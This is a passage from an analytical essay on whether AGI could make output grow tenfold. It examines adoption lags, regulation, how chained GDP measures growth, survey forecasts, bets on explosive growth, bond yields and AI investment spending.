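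None of the scenarios from Korinek and colleagues covers this danger, because their model does not include the effect of job losses on spending. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) criticises the scenarios, and most economic studies of AI, for focusing on how much more the economy could produce and rarely on what people would want the extra productivity for. This criticism is fair for forecasts of the next few years.

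Moll has also bet on his view. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from three people who expect faster growth, including the philosopher William MacAskill. Moll's side loses if US real GDP per head grows by at least 15 per cent within a year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. Both sides would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 per cent. The bet doesn't test for growth of 10 to 15 per cent, or for growth after 2033, so a win for Moll's side would only partly support Moll and Imas's claim.

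### Does slow adoption stop mattering?

Their case depends most on the first condition, because businesses have often been slow to adopt new technology. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also depend on adoption. Conversable Economist reports that the OECD expects AI to add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in large rich economies if adoption is slow, and up to 1.3 points if AI spreads as quickly as mobile phones did and also becomes more capable.

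Cunningham's reply that growth would overcome even a 20-year lag assumes that potential output doubles every year. The next table applies the same lag to slower growth in potential output, with no other source of growth. Each year, actual output closes about 3.5 per cent of the gap between it and potential output.

| Growth of potential output | Years to tenfold without a lag | Years to tenfold with the lag | First year of growth above 10% with the lag | Size after 15 years with the lag (today = 1) |
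|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3 | 7.6 | 3rd | 1,560 |
| 30% | 8.8 | 17 | 7th | 6.5 |
| 18% | 14 | 24 | 12th | 2.6 |
| 10% | 24 | 38 | Never | 1.5 |

Cunningham's argument works if potential output doubles every year. If it grows 18 per cent a year, as in Korinek and Suh's model, the lag adds ten years, and growth averages about 6.5 per cent over the first 15 years. That is much closer to Moll and Imas's baseline than to explosive growth, even though AGI exists from the start.

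A more serious problem is that the argument adds the output of businesses that use AI to the output of those that don't, which assumes that plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. After five years, businesses in this example have handed over only 16 per cent of work to AI. If tasks are complements, the remaining 84 per cent holds production back, even though AI could do it.

In one scenario, businesses hand half of the remaining human tasks to AI every 20 years, and AI does its tasks without limit and at no cost. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who move freely, output grows by 7 per cent a year and reaches ten times its starting level in 33 years. With an elasticity of 0.3, output grows by 5 per cent a year and takes 47 years to rise tenfold. Making AI more productive would not shorten either period.

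Cunningham could answer that adoption need not happen task by task. A new company run entirely by AI could mill the flour, bake the bread and deliver it without waiting for existing bakeries to change, and it could expand as fast as it could build. Then his way of adding up output would be about right. Such a company is plausible in manufacturing and software, but harder to imagine in hospitals, railways and power grids, where a newcomer usually has to connect to existing systems.

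The lag may also be much shorter than 20 years. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, people use AI for 10 per cent of suitable work in mid-2026 and 20 per cent at the start of 2030. At that pace, the share still done without AI would halve in about 20 years. It would halve in six years in the substantial scenario and three in the extreme one. For adoption alone to produce growth above 10 per cent, this share would have to halve in less than about ten years with an elasticity of 0.3, or less than about 15 with 0.5. So if AI could do every task, even adoption at the substantial scenario's pace would be enough to prove Moll and Imas wrong. Their forecast is more likely to hold if AI remains unable to do much physical work until the late 2030s.

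### Could regulation hold growth down?

Laws can lengthen the lag. Erdil and Besiroglu include regulation among nine objections to explosive growth and conclude that the objections don't decisively rule it out. Even if they are right, regulation could still make explosive growth unlikely.

The faster the economy could otherwise grow, the stricter the rules would have to be. If potential output doubled every year, rules that kept output at today's level would, after five years, be preventing 97 per cent of what the economy could produce. At 18 per cent growth, they would be preventing 56 per cent. Cunningham expects the incentives to get round the rules to be enormous, but they would be much weaker at the slower growth rate.

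A rule that requires five years of testing before each new use of AI would delay a tenfold rise by about five years if many tests could run at once. Bans could delay it longer, but only if they covered almost the whole world. If countries with 90 per cent of world output banned AGI and stopped growing, world output would still become ten times larger once output in the countries that allowed AGI had grown 91-fold. That would take six and a half years if their output doubled annually, 17 years at 30 per cent annual growth and 27 years at 18 per cent. These countries would also need enough land, energy and minerals for an economy nine times the size of today's world economy, and the countries with bans could refuse to sell them any.

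## Would GDP record the change?

The growth models behind the tenfold claim mostly treat output as a single good, so ten times the output means ten times as much of that good. Real economies produce millions of different goods, and AGI would not multiply them all equally. If computing grew a thousandfold and the number of haircuts stayed the same, the rise in real GDP would depend on how statisticians weighted the two.

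### Adding bread to haircuts

Statisticians weight each good by its share of spending. If people spend 20 per cent of their money on bread and buy 5 per cent more of it, bread adds about one percentage point to real growth.

Those shares change from year to year, so the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) keeps updating them. It works out each year's growth twice, at the previous year's prices and at the current year's, and takes the geometric mean. BEA's *Estimating Methods* gives the formula as

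F = √[(Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀)],

where p is price, q is quantity, and 0 and 1 stand for the previous and current years. If F is 1.03, real GDP has grown by 3 per cent. The BEA then multiplies the yearly results together, which economists call chaining.

Suppose a town spends half its money on AI-made goods and half on human services. The quantity of AI-made goods doubles every year and the quantity of services never changes. The table shows total output as a multiple of its starting level.

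| Years | Quantity of AI-made goods | Total at first-year prices | Chained total, AI share stays at 50% | Chained total, AI share falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 16.5 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512.5 | 32 | 2.1 |

In the fourth column, AI-made goods halve in price every year relative to services, so people keep spending half their money on them. In the last column, their relative price drops by three-quarters every year, and after five years they take only 3 per cent of spending. The town produces the same things in both cases. After five years, its output has grown at least tenfold at first-year prices, but not on either chained measure. If AI-made goods' share of spending keeps falling, chained output never gets much above twice its starting level.

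First-year prices exaggerate the gain, because nobody would have bought 1,024 times as many AI-made goods at the original price. Tenth-year prices understate the gain, and with constant spending shares they show total output only doubling over the ten years.

The BEA used a single year's prices to calculate real GDP until 1996. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated how fast the US economy grew in 1998 at the prices of various years. Growth was 4.5 per cent at 1995 prices, 18.8 per cent at 1980 prices and 37.4 per cent at 1970 prices, when computing power was extremely expensive. The last figure would pass the 30 per cent test for explosive growth, although few people remember 1998 as a year of explosive growth.

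### AI's own output

The quantity of AI output is already soaring while its price collapses. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 94 per cent a year. They define "AI GDP" as the value of AI services and newly trained models, minus the cost of the electricity and labour used to produce them. In the United States, AI GDP rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025 at current prices. After they adjusted for quality, it rose 744-fold, to $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, more than the whole US economy produced in 2023.

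GDP shows nothing like this, partly because AI GDP at current prices is less than 1 per cent of the US total and so gets little weight. Businesses also use much of AI's output as an input, like a bakery's flour, and GDP counts only final products. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality gains would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025 if all of them had passed into final products. They call this an upper bound and don't claim official figures are wrong by that much. Their quality adjustment relies on test scores, and a model that does better on tests may be only slightly more useful to a business.

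They think the statistics could change abruptly if AI became a close substitute for workers. Buyers would then compare AI's price with wages, the price might fall more slowly, and growth in AI output would show up in GDP. In the two-good example, the town would move from the last column towards the fourth. But AI's price would stay near wages only while compute was scarce, since competition would otherwise push the price down towards the running cost.

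### When new goods slow measured growth

Full automation would remove one source of slow growth from the example, because machines could provide the services too. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) argues that measured growth might still slow, because the same technology would let people make things that don't exist yet.

In his example, people's well-being is

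u = ln(x₁) + x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of two goods. Each extra unit of good 1 adds less than the one before, but each extra unit of good 2 always adds the same amount. At first only good 1 exists, and GDP grows by 2 per cent a year. Then a breakthrough automates all production and makes good 2 possible. For 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30 per cent a year. People put all the extra capacity into good 2, and GDP also grows by 30 per cent a year.

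After that, output of good 1 doubles every year and productivity in good 2 stops improving. Good 1 accounts for only one sixty-seventh of spending, so GDP grows by 1.5 per cent a year (100/67), which is slower than before the breakthrough. If nobody had invented good 2, GDP would grow by 100 per cent a year, but people would be worse off.

This is a better argument about growth rates than about the tenfold claim. GDP rises 67-fold during the 14 fast years and passes ten times its starting level in less than eight years.

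A slow-growing good could delay a tenfold rise much more if it arrived earlier. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5 per cent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and performances increase by only 1 per cent a year. As people get all the food they want, they spend a larger share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 per cent towards 1 per cent. A tenfold rise takes 47 years at 5 per cent growth and 231 years at 1 per cent.

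The people in this economy have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and they also have music, yet their real GDP ends up lower. If the quartets then disappeared, real GDP would fall further, although the food supply would be the same as if quartets had never existed. Two economies that started alike and now produce identical goods can therefore have different real GDPs, because their production changed differently in between.

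Trammell's formal version is titled "Hyperbolic goods, exponential GDP". "Hyperbolic" means that output becomes infinite at a definite date, as in the most extreme growth models. The model has an endless series of goods, each of which becomes free at its own date n. At time t, one unit of money buys 1/(n − t) units of good n, which becomes infinite as t reaches n. The benefit from x units of any good is 1 − e^(−x), so people soon have enough of each good and move on to the next.

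If one unit of time in the model is a century, GDP grows by a constant 4 per cent a year, even though the output of every good eventually explodes. This is because growth in consumption multiplied by spending is the same for every good that people pay for. For example, consumption of a good that will be free in ten years grows by 4.3 per cent a year. Consumption of a good that will be free in one year grows by 22 per cent, but people spend only a fifth as much on it as on the first good.

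Something like this has happened to old books. Anyone with an internet connection can open as many copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, and readers spend their money on new books.

In the model, though, well-being rises by the same amount every year, so GDP misses an explosion only in people's ability to make older goods. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) presents a model with the opposite mismatch, in which a constant number of new goods each year is enough to keep measured GDP growing at a steady rate, without exponential growth in quantity, quality or variety.

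In a reply to the 2025 essay, Jess Riedel called Trammell's effect essentially the cost disease again. Riedel thinks the slowdown comes from what people want, and that automation would cause it only by an odd coincidence. Trammell answers that it wouldn't be a coincidence, because the advances that automate existing work would also change which goods people can make. He would still be surprised if this effect outweighed the boost from automation, and new goods that improved faster than average would add to the boost. In 2026, after allowing for bottlenecks such as land, he estimated a chance of about one half that real GDP growth will peak at more than ten times its present rate.

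### Things without a price

GDP also leaves out much of what people get for free. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked US users whether they would give up AI chatbots for a month in return for a payment that varied at random from $1 to $500. In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50, which puts the value of chatbots to 115 million users at $172 billion a year. By comparison, AI companies' revenue from consumers worldwide was about $14.2 billion in 2025. Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?* puts the US value at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

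Even $183 billion is only about 0.6 per cent of US GDP. The estimate is also uncertain, because nobody actually had to give up chatbots and a minority of keen users accounts for most of the total. The median user in March wanted only about $11 to give them up, and if everyone had valued chatbots at that amount, the total would have been $16 billion. But 12 per cent of users refused $500, and the estimate excludes any value above that. GDP has always left out this kind of benefit. For example, most people would pay far more for tap water than their water company charges, but GDP doesn't include the difference.

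Unpaid work at home is a much larger omission. BEA's *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics* estimates that cooking, cleaning, childcare and similar work made up 16 per cent of an extended version of US GDP in 2024. If home robots raised this output tenfold and the rest of the economy stayed the same, extended GDP would be 2.4 times as large at today's prices, but ordinary GDP would record only the sale of the robots.

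AI may already be changing what people get done at home. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. They compared households whose earlier browsing suggested that ChatGPT would be more or less useful to them. Taking up ChatGPT led people to spend more time on leisure sites and about the same time on productive tasks, such as studying and looking for work. Blank and colleagues infer that people became 76 to 176 per cent more efficient at these tasks. The researchers could see how long people spent online but not what they achieved, so the size of the estimated gain depends heavily on their model.

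Free AI can even lower GDP. If a family does its tax return with a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant £200, GDP falls by £200 unless the accountant finds other work.

### Longer lives and repaired damage

GDP counts what people spend on medicine but not the extra years they live. Nathan Rothschild was enormously rich when he died in 1836 of an infection, and antibiotics might well have saved him. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) try to include the value of extra years of life by looking at how much money people want for taking risks. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,370 for a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they value one life at $13.7 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation uses.

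People with better lives have more to lose by dying, but richer people also care less about each extra dollar. Trammell and Jones correct for this with the formula

growth in well-being = growth in the value of a life + ρ − i,

where ρ measures people's impatience, which they set at 1 per cent a year, and i is the interest rate. By this measure, well-being over a lifetime in the United States has risen five or seven times since 1940, depending on the data. A standard calculation based on consumption gives about two.

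Both results are preliminary. An error of one percentage point in the interest rate would change the total by a factor of 2.3 over the 84 years. The version that gives a sevenfold rise also implies that well-being has fallen by about a fifth since 1980, which is hard to believe.

Nguyen points out that GDP also sometimes rises after accidents and natural disasters, because people spend money on repairs. The same applies to cyberattacks. If an attack wipes a family's computer and they pay £300 to have it fixed, GDP counts the £300 but not the lost photographs. An attack that closes a bakery for a week does reduce GDP, by the value of the bread the bakery would have sold minus the cost of the flour it would have used.

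Investment is another reason GDP can rise faster than living standards. The IMF (2026) notes that GDP includes the huge spending on AI equipment immediately but does not capture much of AI's effect on productivity elsewhere. Full automation could widen the gap between output and what people consume. If saving rose from about a fifth of income to more than half, as in Korinek and Suh's model, a tenfold rise in output would raise consumption only 5.6-fold.

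### Which tenfold?

Tenfold rises in physical output, real GDP and well-being are three different predictions. Robots could make ten times as much of everything people buy today while chained GDP rose much less, because people had moved most of their spending to new goods. A treatment that added 20 healthy years to everyone's life could greatly improve well-being without much effect on output or GDP.

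Forecasters should therefore say which of the three they mean and, if they mean GDP, whether they use chained figures or fixed prices. Russell's goal is a comfortable standard of living for everyone, so consumption per person at comparable prices would measure it better than world GDP. Musk's prediction is about the size of the economy, so chained real GDP is the obvious test.

Other measures could help to show what GDP misses, though each has a serious flaw.

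| Measure | What it would show | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | How much physical activity the economy supports | It can fall without any loss of output. Ending combustion losses alone could cut it by more than half. |
| Physical output, such as homes, robots and tonnes of steel | Whether machines are making more of today's goods | The quantities have no common unit, and they miss better quality and new goods. |
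| Life expectancy | Whether people are living longer | It can't plausibly rise tenfold, and it shows little about how well people live. |

Trammell doubts that any one index would serve every purpose, and warns against going back to fixed prices to measure physical output. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at today's prices would rise by about 20 million times world GDP, assuming $2 a litre, even though the main change would be free juice for people at the beach.

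Another measure is how many times over a future economy could produce everything the world produces today. Riedel points out that this has the opposite fault, because in the long run the answer would depend on whichever of today's goods improved most slowly. A world with unlimited food, housing and medicine could score low on this measure because violin lessons were still expensive.

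## What do forecasts, markets and current data say?

Most forecasts of AI's effect on the economy are forecasts of real GDP, despite its faults. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists how much various people expect AI to add to annual growth. Economists at Goldman Sachs said 1.5 percentage points in March 2023, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek said 2.8 two months later. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range of published forecasts at 0.1 to 30 points. If growth without AI is 2 per cent, the lowest forecast would make the US economy about 1.2 times its present size in ten years, and the highest 16 times.

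Almost all economists expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points to growth, while people in the AI industry expect much more, according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). But the article relies on a list of published predictions, which isn't a fair sample of either group, since people with striking views are more likely to publish them.

### Surveys of economists and AI experts

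Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) chose their respondents more systematically in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5 per cent a year, a little above the 2.0 per cent that governments and banks typically expect.

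The respondents also forecast growth assuming "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. The researchers told respondents that the scenario described what AI could do, and that businesses might take longer to use it.

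Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports the median growth forecasts for this scenario. The table also includes figures from a second survey, conducted in June and July 2026 and described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The last column assumes growth continues at the 2050 rate until output is ten times larger.

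| Who made the forecast | Economy | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2050 | Years to tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | United States | 3.3% | 3.5% | 67 |
| AI experts | United States | 3.7% | 5.3% | 45 |
| Expert panel, summer 2026 | Advanced economies | – | 5% | 47 |
| The same panel | Emerging and developing economies | – | About 6% | 40 |

The AI experts' 5.3 per cent is much closer to the economists' forecast than to the 30 per cent that some people in the industry predict. The most outspoken people in AI are apparently not typical of the field. The medians also don't show how uncertain the respondents were. In the second survey, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10 per cent in 2050.

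### Why so little growth from such capable AI?

These forecasts are puzzling when compared with the growth models. Robots that can work in any factory and AI that does years of research in days sound like the start of explosive growth, yet the economists expect a growth rate of only 3.5 per cent two decades later.

Slow adoption is one explanation. Economists in the study pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise measured productivity, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Slow adoption explains the 2030 forecast better than the 2050 one, because it only delays growth, and businesses should be well into catching up 20 years after AI became this capable. In the earlier example where businesses handed AI half of the remaining human tasks every 20 years, output grew by 5 per cent a year even with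 an elasticity of 0.3.

EconoTimes also lists shortages of energy and chips, trade conflict, climate change, ageing populations and reduced immigration. Shortages of energy and chips could well slow growth. Ageing populations and reduced immigration are odd reasons to expect slow growth if machines can do most workers' jobs.

A better explanation is that the survey questions were about AI that can do most tasks, not all of them. If people still have to do some essential work, that work can keep growth low for decades. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about AGI that can do everything.

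Cunningham thinks the two camps disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues found that most of the long-run disagreement remained when everyone assumed the same progress. But Cunningham's claim is about AI that leaves people nothing essential to do, and respondents who assumed "rapid" progress could still disagree about how much work would be left for people.

Asterisk instead attributes the disagreement to weak arguments on both sides. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts to estimate the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 per cent and the median AI expert 25 per cent. The two groups then read each other's arguments, with prizes for predicting what the other group would say. The superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 per cent,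 while the AI experts' stayed at 25 per cent. In a later experiment, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case in terms that side accepted, and their views didn't converge either.

The essay, by a sceptic of explosive growth, concludes that people rely on their initial beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence almost unrelated to AI. That seems to describe people accurately. But weak arguments on both sides should leave everyone less certain, and 2.5 per cent is a rather confident estimate for the next 75 years.

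### The $44 trillion economy

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the IMF and World Bank that one of the company's models showed US GDP reaching $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion. He said this "sounds very outlandish" but followed from the technology continuing to improve, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026). He had earlier made a more cautious prediction, of growth of 3 to 5 per cent a year, in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*.

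The $44 trillion figure, in 2025 prices, comes from the "extreme" scenario by Korinek and colleagues, yet it is less than one and a half times current US output. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents this scenario as one of several possible futures, including a modest one with GDP of $34.1 trillion. Some of the economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed.

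Anthropic also asked nearly 11,000 Americans in August 2026 how capable they expected AI to become and how much people would use it, then put their answers into the model. The typical answers implied that GDP in 2030 would be 10 per cent higher than without AI, or more than 2 extra percentage points of growth a year. Yet the public in the earlier survey forecast total growth of only 2.5 per cent. The samples differ, but people's beliefs about AI seem to imply more growth than they predict when asked directly. Either the model overestimates the growth, or people haven't worked out what their beliefs imply for the economy.

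Some forecasters are in between. On an Epoch AI podcast, the organisation's director, Jaime Sevilla, and his colleague Yafah Edelman discussed a projection of 10 per cent growth a year by 2035. One of them expected economists to call it insanely high and AI people to call it insanely low.

### What the bets would settle

Moll has bet that US real GDP per head will not grow by 15 per cent by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the parties will measure growth by comparing each quarter's official chained figure with the highest figure from at least a year earlier. They will count only humans in the population, even if statisticians later include AI systems.

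MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. The winners collect inflation-adjusted sums as soon as a qualifying figure appears.

The result would be almost too close to call under Anthropic's extreme scenario. Total GDP grows by 15.4 per cent in the scenario's final year, or 14.8 per cent per head if the population grows by half a per cent. The parties have agreed to wait for the government's third estimate if the result is between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent.

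EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives different stakes in November, with Moll risking $80,000 against $20,000. It also puts Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and Robin Hanson on the other. Hanson's model gives 45 per cent annual growth once machines can do human jobs, so he presumably doubts they will be able to by 2033.

The odds of four to one are only a rough guide to what either side believes, because an extra $40,000 would matter less in a country growing by 15 per cent a year than in one that had stagnated. People who expect fast growth therefore need generous odds to make the bet worthwhile.

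Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a longer bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if, in any single year by 2043, world output or world energy use rises at least 30 per cent above its previous yearly peak. The energy condition would capture a boom in physical production that chained GDP understated.

### What interest rates can show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look for a forecast in the bond market. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If many people expected this, lenders could charge more, and real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, would rise. Economists write the relationship as

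r = ρ + γ × g,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1 per cent and γ at 1, growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 18 per cent gives 19 per cent.

Investors are uncertain about growth, but Chow and colleagues say this doesn't change the core logic, because the interest rate then reflects a weighted average of the possible growth rates. The weights matter a great deal over long periods. A bond pays the same in a rich future as in an ordinary one, but a dollar is worth less to people who are ten times richer, so the rich future gets less weight in the bond's price.

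The next table applies this to a 30-year bond, with γ set to 1. Consumption per person either rises tenfold over the 30 years or grows by 2 per cent a year.

| Chance of a tenfold rise within 30 years | Increase in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 1.8 points |
| 100% | 6.0 points |

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives a yield of 2.7 per cent for 30-year US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. That is about what the formula gives for ordinary growth, and far below the 9 per cent that would be expected if investors were certain of a tenfold rise. So bond investors clearly don't regard a tenfold rise by the 2050s as certain. They might still give it a one-in-five chance, which would be hard to detect in the yield because government borrowing and many other things can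 move interest rates by half a point.

Wachter and Wachter reach a similar result with a more elaborate model. In their main case, long-run growth averages about 7 per cent a year but is very uncertain, and the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Faster growth would also make it easier for governments to repay their debts, which could lower their bond yields and hide part of the rise in the safe rate.

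### What the spending on AI implies

Companies' spending on AI implies a more optimistic forecast than bonds do. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and other equipment. They plan to invest about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, of the Wharton School and the investment firm Point72, estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, although none of the companies has announced a figure for that year.

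They then ask how productive the AI sector must become for this spending not to lose money. Their calculation takes four steps.

1. AI equipment lasts about four years, so a quarter of it wears out each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the companies owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of it.
2. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times that stock.
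3. If productivity rises by a factor of m, companies will want m times as much equipment. They must buy the extra equipment and replace what wears out over four years, which costs (1.75 × m − 0.75) times the original stock.
4. Setting this equal to 3.95 gives m = 2.7.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, a 2.7-fold rise in the AI sector's productivity adds only about 5 per cent to GDP by 2030, because the sector was about 3 per cent of the economy. They then allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50 per cent chance. One more jump raises the gain to 20 per cent, and two raise it to 58 per cent, which they call the "singularity" path. They derive only the first jump from investment figures, and chose 50 per cent for the later ones because it represents the greatest uncertainty. The 58 per cent estimate is therefore much less well supported than the 5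 per cent one.

For the years after 2030, they use share prices. Companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, pay dividends worth 1.06 per cent of their share price. If investors want a return of nearly 8 per cent, they must expect dividends to grow by nearly 7 per cent a year for a very long time. That matches a 4 per cent chance each year of another jump in AI productivity.

Even on the singularity path, the paper's expected gain by 2050 is about 200 per cent in its introduction and 231 per cent in its detailed results, so AI alone would make the economy 3 to 3.3 times as large. Adding ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year from 2024 brings this to 5 to 5.5 times. The highest tenth of simulations on that path would reach eight or nine times, so a tenfold rise by 2050 is just beyond what this method produces from its most optimistic starting point.

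### What if investors are wrong?

All of this assumes the companies are not wasting their money. Wachter and Wachter themselves mention the late 1990s, when telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. The same calculation in 1999 would have implied an enormous rise in productivity. Companies may also overspend because each hopes to win a market that has room for fewer than five winners.

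A fall in share prices would hardly change the estimates. If the S&P 500 fell by 10 per cent and dividends stayed the same, the dividend yield would rise from 1.06 to 1.2 per cent, and the implied growth rate would drop by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is a weakness of the method, because the implied growth of 7 per cent depends mainly on the assumption that investors want shares to return 5 percentage points more than safe bonds. If they want only 3 points more, the same share prices imply growth of 4.6 per cent.

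Lower spending would matter more. If the five companies spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, the implied productivity jump would be 2.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold. If they had kept spending at the 2025 level in both years, it would be 1.7-fold.

### Growth and productivity so far

The broad economic figures show no acceleration. The IMF expects world growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026, about the usual rate. US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.5 per cent in the second quarter. In July, the average forecast for US growth was 2.1 per cent for both 2026 and 2027, according to the investment research firm Zacks.

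Spending on AI accounts for a good part of US growth, but economists disagree about how much. EconoTimes reports an estimate that it contributed 1.39 percentage points over the four quarters to September 2026. Wachter and Wachter cite a much lower figure for the end of 2025, less than half a percentage point, or about a fifth of the 2.2 per cent growth.

Imports explain some of the disagreement. If a US company buys $100 million of chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports because GDP counts only what the country produces, so the purchase adds nothing to US GDP. Signal Briefing's *The AI-GDP measurement gap* (2026), an unsigned business briefing, says that earlier claims put AI's share of 2025 growth at 39 to 92 per cent, and that economists at several banks have since cut their estimates because of imports.

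Building data centres also raises GDP whether or not the AI inside them is useful, so productivity is a better sign of AI's usefulness. US productivity has improved, but Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* points out that the improvement began well before most people used AI, and suggests that a shortage of workers pushed firms to invest in labour-saving equipment. The US Congressional Budget Office nevertheless added a productivity gain from AI to its forecasts in February 2026. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that the government could count on tax revenue that never arrives.

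Even if AI is raising productivity, the effect would be hard to detect so far. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI in about 1.4 per cent of US work in mid-2026. If AI made that work 35 per cent more productive, total productivity would rise by about half a per cent over several years, too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

### Nordhaus's tests for an acceleration

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth. He reasoned that information technology could make growth accelerate only if it substituted well for other inputs, with an elasticity of substitution above one. Computers and software would then take a growing share of spending and capital as they got cheaper, and capital would take a growing share of income, well before that explosive growth arrived.

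He found that most of these signs were missing from the US data. Two were present, but they were changing so slowly that an acceleration still seemed many decades away.

| Sign | What Nordhaus found | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| People spend a growing share on information technology as it gets cheaper | No | Computers' share of income fell from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent after the late 1990s. AI output is under 1 per cent of GDP. |
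| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Some improvement, which began before AI was in wide use |
| Capital grows faster and faster compared with output | No | AI investment is soaring, but without it business investment in equipment would have fallen in late 2025. |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | About 40 per cent. It reaches 55 per cent by 2030 in Anthropic's extreme scenario. |
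| Information technology's share of capital rises | Yes, slowly | The five companies' spending rose from 3.3 per cent of US private investment in 2022 to a forecast 13.7 per cent in 2026. |

The last sign has changed most since Nordhaus wrote. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, AI equipment will be worth about $1.7 trillion at the end of 2027, or 2.5 per cent of all US private capital, though such percentages are somewhat too high because the companies also build abroad. If AI equipment kept growing 2.7-fold every four years while other capital grew by 2 per cent a year, it would match all other capital by about 2043. Four years of a boom are a poor basis for such a projection, but the same calculation on Nordhaus's data gave a far later date.

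The missing signs are weaker evidence about AGI itself than about the path towards it. Nordhaus's tests can detect a gradual acceleration over decades. But if a few tasks that only people can do hold back everything else, growth could stay close to normal until machines learn to do the last of them, and the tests would give little warning.
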